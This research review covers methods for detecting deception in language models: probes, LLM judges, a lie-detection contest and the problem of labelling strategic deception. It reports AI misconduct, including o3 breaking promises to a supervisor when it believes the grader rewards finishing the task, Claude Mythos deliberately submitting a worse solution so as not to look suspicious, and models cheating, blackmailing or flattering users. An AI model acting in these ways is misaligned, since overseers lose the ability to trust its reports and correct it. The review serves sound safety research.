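In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. It used models from three families, including versions with extra training to lie in different styles, and two validation datasets called Iris and Notus. EleutherAI published the scores of the organisers' baseline detectors along with its own. The averages over the three model families were:

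| Detector | Is it a probe? | AUROC on Iris | AUROC on Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | no | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Probe averaged over the reply | yes | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | yes | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | yes | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI's improved judge | no | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| The same judge with signals from inside the model | partly | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

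The baseline judge did better than the baseline probes, but only on Iris. On Notus, all four performed close to chance. EleutherAI improved the judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, by breaking its task into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the reply, then rewrote the reply as a plain list of claims, and finally decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive.

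This method is largely fact-checking, which works when the model being tested can answer the question correctly. EleutherAI tested such judges on replies whose wording gave no evidence of lying. It used 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Judges still distinguished the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judge model could answer the question itself worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from similar texts, so whether one can answer a question is a good clue to whether another can. The clue would fail for a secret that only one model has, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

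Probes don't have to rely on shared knowledge, but EleutherAI's linear probes were erratic across a collection of 28 datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and fell below 0.5 on others. EleutherAI's final entry used one linear probe, and only for conversations in which the model had used tools and the judge had found no claim to check. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the entry that won on the hidden test data, among detectors with access to a model's internals, scored the suspect model's own judgement of the transcript, so it also did not use an ordinary probe as its main signal.

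### Attempted remedies

One remedy is to test probes on true and false replies that follow the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or a phrenologist, and as an ordinary assistant. When each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, most earlier probes scored AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But the label could be inferred from the prompt alone, since every falsehood followed a character prompt. The researchers then placed the true and the false reply after the same character prompt. The AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

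Their own probe, which they trained partly on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, barely dropped in score and stayed at 0.900 or above in all three models. It is still a linear probe, so its advantage came mainly from the choice of training examples. But all the questions were about plain facts, so detecting truth was enough to pass.

A second remedy is to limit the information a probe can learn from. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, asked a model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. They then trained probes only on each reply's position along those three directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, this improved transfer between most pairs of datasets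 but lost some accuracy on data like that used in training.

Al Zami and colleagues tried a version of this on larger models. Instead of training a probe on lies, they used the direction given by the difference between the average deceptive character and the average honest one. At layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, this direction usually scored false denials of knowledge as less deceptive than honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.148. The original characters deceive by controlling what they disclose, so the researchers added characters that pretend not to know things. In three of the four models, the new direction ranked lies across Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset. But its improvement on denials came from their wording. When the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest, the direction did no better on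 Llama than random directions.

They therefore built another direction for denials. They chose 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and entered the same denial after each. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two groups, which should reflect whether the model knows the answer. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. It comes closer than the other remedies to measuring what makes a denial a lie, although the two groups of questions also differed in topic and form. When allowed to flag 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

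Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training data and restricted the activations. They worked with the 100 directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most in a set of role-playing scenarios. A language model looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each direction and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. The researchers then trained a probe using only the 19 directions it rated best:

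| Test data | AUROC with full activations | With the 19 selected directions | With directions chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column isn't a fair test, because Yoo and Skapars used labels from the test data to choose the directions. But it does show that the role-playing scenarios contained enough information to train a much better probe. Ordinary training gave the most weight to other directions, and when Yoo and Skapars kept only those directions, the probe transferred about as poorly as it did with the full activations.

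### Many forms of lying, or too little variety in training

These failures have two likely explanations. Models may not represent all kinds of lie in the same way, so a probe trained on one kind has little to detect in another. Or the training sets may be too narrow, so probes learn to recognise an instruction, a role or a phrase instead of lying itself.

EleutherAI leans toward the view that lying takes several forms, because its probes worked in some settings and reversed in others. But a reversal is weak evidence for this, because a probe that tracks compliance will reverse whenever lying switches from breaking the rules to following them, even if the model also has a general signal for lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* has better evidence. Its probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave very similar scores to the same replies, while its probe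 for citing invented sources gave different ones. This suggests that lying takes a few forms, rather than one for each type people can name.

There is stronger evidence that detectors fail on new kinds of lie because their training is too narrow. Von Klinski and colleagues made a linear probe far more reliable largely by adding one kind of example to its training data. Goyal and colleagues' detectors, trained on one kind of lie, averaged 0.67 on others. Al Zami and colleagues averaged about 0.92 on Llama by training a probe on all the other datasets together and leaving out the denials of knowledge. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and datasets, but the gap is large.

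Varied training data alone isn't enough, however. Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing by mixing lie types, perhaps because many of their labels were wrong. When Cooney and colleagues trained a detector of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design on a wider range of instructions, its median balanced accuracy across their models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. More instructions don't help if the examples are still labelled only by which instruction the model received. The examples need to separate lying from whatever usually accompanies it.

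Narrow training therefore probably explains most of the failures on plain factual lies. It less clearly explains the failures on denials of knowledge and on trained lies, where even the better detectors found only a weak signal. Both explanations may be partly right. A probe trained on many kinds of lie could succeed by adding up several separate signals, as Ying and colleagues' joint truth probe might, and would then miss a new kind of lie.

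To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to train a detector on data in which lying, instructions and wording vary independently. They would then need to test it on a kind of lie left out of that data, told by models whose beliefs they have verified. None of these studies does all of this.

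## Intentions and values: what would make a label correct

To label a lie, researchers have to know what a model represents as true. To label strategic deception, they also have to know what the model is trying to achieve, because the same false statement could be part of a plan, a trained reflex or a line spoken in character. The text alone doesn't show an aim, but an aim affects what an agent would do in different circumstances, and researchers can test that.

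### Intention as a counterfactual

An agent intends to mislead someone if it would have acted differently had it not expected its action to give that person a false belief. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

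In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the payment, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition excludes foreseen side effects, although lawyers also use a wider notion of intent that includes them. The definition does include necessary steps toward a goal, so a robot that has to avoid being switched off to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

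Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply an earlier version of this definition to a simple war game. An army is strong with a probability of 90% and otherwise weak. It either defends its position or retreats. An enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which for a weak army is to retreat. In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army's points are:

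| Weak army's choice | Enemy attacks after a retreat | Enemy never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

Defending is better for the weak army in the actual game, but retreating would be better if the enemy were certain not to attack, so the army defends in order to prevent an attack. This counts as deception because the army intends to cause the enemy's decision, the enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, and the army doesn't believe this itself.

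These definitions refer only to behaviour. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The enemy meets both conditions. But the army defends whether it is strong or weak, so by this definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has observed whether it is strong. It counts as a deceiver only because the definition of deception requires the absence of a belief. A known falsehood requires more, because the model has to represent the statement as false.

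We can't look up a language model's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues add a test that doesn't need them. An observer fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. In their test of GPT-4, a user asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat the problem alone. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, so by this test it had intended to make the user seek help.

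Another case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A counterfactual test can label an intention only if the change affects nothing except the outcome being tested. Replacing "key" with "keys" nearly meets this condition, unlike adding a sentence about explosives.

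### Reflexes and plans

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labels they need. They say that testing a detector requires examples that one can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that calling an example strategically deceptive means making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. In their view, the examples in use don't establish what those beliefs and goals are, so nobody can show that a detector works on strategic deception.

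One reason is that deceptive behaviour need not involve a plan. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals:

| Level | Animal or human example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator trained to produce pictures that another network can't tell from real ones |
| Conditioned | A dog whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden | A model trained to answer wrongly when the user is called Alice |
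| Tactical | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

Strategic deception is misleading behaviour chosen because of what someone else will believe. A poker player's bluff qualifies, since the player would act differently against an opponent who never folds. A stick insect's disguise doesn't, because the insect can't stop being deceptive. A dog that whines at the door is harder to classify. It can stop, and its owner may come to believe that it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens doors. One can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it goes on whining as before, that suggests the whining is a habit.

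The same question arises for models. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loans. The training rewarded decisions biased toward some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but say only further experiments could settle the question.

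### Role-play and changed beliefs

A second reason for doubt is that many test cases have a model play a part, and an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to deceive the audience. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. MASK would label this reply dishonest, although it reads more like a scene from a novel.

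Smith and colleagues tested whether models rate such prompts as believable by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each one in real use. They included prompts from real applications for comparison. All the models except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than the real prompts. The question itself may have lowered the ratings, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote each prompt most likely had. For MASK, it often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, which it seldom did for the real prompts.

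These results show what the models conclude when asked but, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that a model treats the scene as fiction while it is answering. The stage directions are better evidence of that because Gemini added them without being asked about realism.

Following an instruction can also look like deception. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the prompt included a question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon, and an instruction to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". A model that wanted to fool the user probably would not have explained this.

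The third reason is that a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then called itself Qwen, which a researcher who knew its usual answer might have labelled a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas after a MASK prompt it nearly always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference, because telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

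That is plausible, but a committed liar would also stick to its story. Identity is also an unusual subject, since a model has little evidence about which company made it apart from its training and its prompt. A sentence in a prompt might not so easily change what a model represents as the capital of Australia. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can't simply assume that a belief carries over from one prompt to another, and many labels for lying depend on that assumption.

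### Ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues consider five ways to avoid these problems and find each useful but insufficient. The most common is to look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Known falsehoods are easier to produce, and a detector for them would catch many deceptive statements. But someone still has to establish what the model believes, which raises all three problems again. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase might know its answer is false, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The detector would also miss models that mislead people without stating a falsehood, as some models in Berger's study did.

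Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. When a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is seldom in doubt, but this method misses deception that the model doesn't write about. Suppose a model deceives in 100 replies and states its intention in the reasoning for 60 of them. The method will label the other 40 as honest. A detector that recognises only written intentions will then get a perfect score while missing 40% of the deception, and a detector that catches all 100 will appear to raise 40 false alarms.

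Smith and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models became able to reason more without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence of unwritten reasoning from an Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that the model was considering how its work would be graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

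Model organisms offer more control, because researchers decide what to train into them. But ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and may produce a reflex like the dog's. Researchers can instead try to implant a belief by training the model on invented documents that treat it as fact. They then have to check that the model believes it, using the same methods as for any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence that the implant worked. Smith and colleagues point to a partial remedy by Cywiński and colleagues, who trained models to hide a belief about the user's gender that still affected the models' behavior.

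A fourth option is to study deception that nobody set up. Models that use tools can act against what they say, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues replied that natural cases have even more possible explanations, and that the models of 2025 might not deceive strategically in natural settings.

A case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, described by Højmark and colleagues, weakens that last doubt. The model gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It chose its action because of what another party would believe, as the poker player does. But the label relies on reasoning the model wrote down, so this case doesn't help with deception that leaves no written trace.

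Finally, researchers can train a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether this has worked without confidently labelled examples of strategic deception, and that a company would need such evidence before taking a costly step like halting a model's release. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

They also ask what would have to be true inside a model for the hope to succeed. If some feature is active whenever a model deceives, a probe that finds it in simple cases will find it in others. At the other extreme, a giant table of stored replies could contain deceptive ones without anything inside it marking them as deceptive. A more realistic case is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, without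 having any internal feature for discovered attacks. Deception could arise in the same way from a model's general planning, and a probe trained on simple lies would then have no shared feature to detect.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best reply to Smith and colleagues is an experiment that changes one of a model's beliefs and measures how its behaviour responds. Højmark and colleagues did this to study reward-seeking, where a model does what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

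To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of programming and the company's leadership prefers another. The researchers swapped these preferences for the second copy. The documents described only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

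The two preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials, the researchers had changed models' beliefs about only one party, and the models had drawn conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please the company's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). With G for the grader's preference and L for the leadership's, it is

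gap = log-odds(feature, when G wants it and L doesn't) − log-odds(feature, when L wants it and G doesn't)

The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In this test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

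| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one run, the late version wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then made the promise anyway. A similar difference appeared in a test about falsifying reports.

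These figures can supply imperfect labels. If the two late copies differ only in the beliefs the researchers gave them, at most 9% of runs would have ended in a broken promise whichever belief the model held. Therefore at least 78 of every 87 broken promises, or 90%, depended on what the model believed about the grader and the leadership. For the early version, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16 out of 40. A researcher who labelled every broken promise by the late copy as an attempt to please the grader would be right about most of them, but the experiment can't show which labels are wrong.

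There are good reasons to trust the method, though not completely. Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms, one meant to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership, and the method usually identified the right target. The exception was the organism trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The method also worked on models that another group's training had led to cheat on programming tests. For one programming feature, this training raised the average difference between copies from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

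But the researchers had to adjust the documents many times to get reliable results, so a result of zero for a new model might mean only that the documents hadn't worked. The extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A more capable model might also detect the implanted belief.

The experiment also labels a motive for breaking a promise, which is different from an intention to mislead the supervisor. Researchers could test for that intention by varying what the model believes about the supervisor, such as whether the supervisor reads the log of the model's tool use. A model that makes false promises in order to mislead should stop once it expects the supervisor to detect them, while a model that makes them out of habit should continue.

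A probe trained on such labels could, like other probes, learn a nuisance attribute instead of the motive. Within one copy, the motive occurs together with the broken promise, so the probe could learn to detect the broken promise. Comparing broken promises from both copies would avoid that, but the probe could then learn to tell the copies apart. Researchers would need to make several copies for each belief and test the probe on copies it wasn't trained on.

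### Whether instruction-trained probes detect intent

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concluded that probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive detect an intent to deceive, but the labels record only which instruction the model received.

A model following an instruction can still have an intention. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. It hinted at a yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast, stopped hinting if the user had already said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. By the behavioural test, it intended to make the user say "banana", even though the aim came from a prompt. A model told to deceive someone could really intend to deceive them in the same sense.

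The training examples for these probes can't show whether a probe detects an intent to deceive or only the instruction to deceive. Researchers wrote the statements in advance, so the model didn't choose what to say or whether to say it. There was also no listener whose beliefs they could vary. A better test would keep the deceptive instruction and vary whether the listener can still be misled. When the listener can't be, the model no longer has a reason to mislead, so a probe for intent should give a lower score, but a probe for the instruction shouldn't.

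In the closest existing test, Jayabahu compared lies and truthful answers given under the same deceptive instruction, and the probes didn't consistently score the lies higher. The evidence so far therefore suggests that these probes detect a situation that calls for deception. That may be enough to catch a model that someone has told to deceive, but it may miss a model that acquired its aim in training, because that model may never see such an instruction.

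### Values and character traits

An intention belongs to a particular act, but a value shows in how someone acts on many occasions. Someone who values honesty tells the truth to friends and strangers, even when it is inconvenient. Dispositionalist philosophers treat beliefs and desires in general this way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which people desire an outcome if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if their beliefs were true.

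A single act is weak evidence of a disposition, and how weak depends on the situation. Suppose one model values honesty and keeps 95% of its promises whatever the grader rewards, while another behaves like the late version of o3. The second model keeps 91% of its promises when it believes the grader rewards honesty, but only 13% when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task. If both models believe the grader rewards honesty, the first is only 1.04 times as likely as the second to keep a promise, so a kept promise barely helps to tell them apart. If both believe the grader rewards finishing the task, the first is about 7 times as likely to keep a promise, so a kept promise is much stronger evidence that the model values honesty.

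Ward and colleagues, for example, discuss agents trained to collect a coin in a video game. One agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to get them. On levels with the coin at the far right, nobody could have told from the agents' behaviour that only one of them was after the coin.

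A single activation has the same weakness as a single act. It may also contain information about fairness simply because the model is reading about an unfair decision. In Ying and colleagues' probes for ethical statements, for example, the labels recorded whether most people would condemn an act, so the probes' success shows that the model has information about common moral opinion, which even a swindler has. To detect whether a model values fairness, a probe would have to predict what the model does when fairness conflicts with something else, such as an instruction or a reward.

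Research on character traits comes closer because it aims to change behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method by Chen and colleagues that starts from only a written description of a trait. The vector is the difference between the averages of two contrasting groups of activations for the trait, the same calculation Li and Kim used for grammatical sentences. Developers can add the vector to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress the trait, or measure how far activations lie along it to monitor the model. In a later study, researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality scales, which include extraversion and agreeableness, and found that they could combine them to adjust several traits at once.

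Steering is a stronger check than accuracy on labelled examples because it tests whether the direction affects the output. But making a model write more agreeably doesn't show how agreeable it is without steering. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov could promote plural verbs with a feature that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose. Steering also doesn't show that the trait persists when circumstances change.

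Some interventions have changed models' behavior as well as their style. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues in which altering a model's representations of emotions changed how often it cheated for reward, blackmailed people or flattered users. This is good evidence that the representations influence behavior. To show that one of these representations is a value, researchers would also have to vary the stakes, the audience and the incentives, and check that the probe's scores predict the model's choices across these conditions.

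### Whether there is a belief to find

All of these methods depend on a model having beliefs and aims definite enough to label. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have them. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it, along with certain desires, predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Representationalists require something inside the system that stands for what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* argues that almost all the theories it considers allow AI agents built on language models to have beliefs and desires.

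But the theories have different consequences for probes. If representationalists are right, a probe could in principle read the belief itself, whereas if interpretationists are right, a model could have a belief that isn't recorded in any single place in its activations, like the chess program's discovered attacks. Smith and colleagues take the interpretationist view. They add that behaviour may not determine exactly what an agent believes. For example, someone who says their keycard is at home may have no settled belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

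Attributing beliefs to people works well because one can usually guess a person's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. An animal's desires are easy to guess, so one can infer its beliefs from its actions. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of language models, and that a model that only converses takes few actions apart from making statements.

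Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the interpretationist idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, then used that estimate to predict the other answers.

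For the most capable models, the single number ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The predictions also held for a new subject and for new ways of describing the decision. For example, a model told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm should act whenever its degree of belief exceeds one third, and so should a model offered a bet at the equivalent odds. Less capable models were much less consistent.

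Smolin and Wilder thus weaken the claim that models' beliefs are too unstable to label, at least for capable models and yes-or-no questions. But the models they studied had no reason to hide what they believed. The study also found that beliefs changed considerably as a model reasoned, so a label based on an earlier answer may be out of date by the time the model makes a statement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models' internal representations seldom satisfied a formal theory of coherent belief exactly, and recommends measuring how close they come.

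Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling something inside a model a representation of belief. Each is a matter of degree:

| Standard | What it requires | How truth probes have done |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions the model should get right | Very well on simple facts |
| Coherence | The readings agree across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements | Badly on negation at first, better with more varied training data |
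| Uniformity | The same way of reading works in every subject | Well across several kinds of truth, badly on sycophantic lies |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief | Interventions change answers, but not always in the expected way |

No single standard is enough, since a probe for common opinion can be accurate on settled questions, and a fictional character's opinions can be coherent. A direction that marks truth in one subject and falsehood in another fails the standard of uniformity, even if a researcher who knew about the reversal could read it perfectly. If nothing in a model meets the standards, Herrmann and Levinstein would conclude that saying the model has beliefs isn't very helpful.

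The standards fit values less well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* applies them to representations of emotion and finds the strongest support for use, partial support for coherence, and no direct equivalent of accuracy. Values also lack an equivalent of accuracy. A belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia is wrong because of a fact about Australia, but no such fact makes valuing fairness accurate or inaccurate.

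*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, a system that would keep a running record of everything an AI believes, wants and intends. It calls this a highly nontrivial research programme. Such a record would have to meet the standard of use, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider harder to test for belief than for grammar. If a researcher changes "people" from plural to singular inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". If a researcher removes a true belief, the change to expect depends on the model's aim, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them to produce different answers.

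Testing for a belief therefore requires some knowledge of the model's aim, and the C-4 example shows that testing for an aim requires some knowledge of its beliefs. Researchers can avoid this circularity by fixing one and inferring the other. Højmark and colleagues fixed beliefs through training and inferred the aim from behaviour. In some of their questions, Smolin and Wilder fixed the aim by stating costs or odds and inferred the belief. To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers would need both results for the same model in the same situation.
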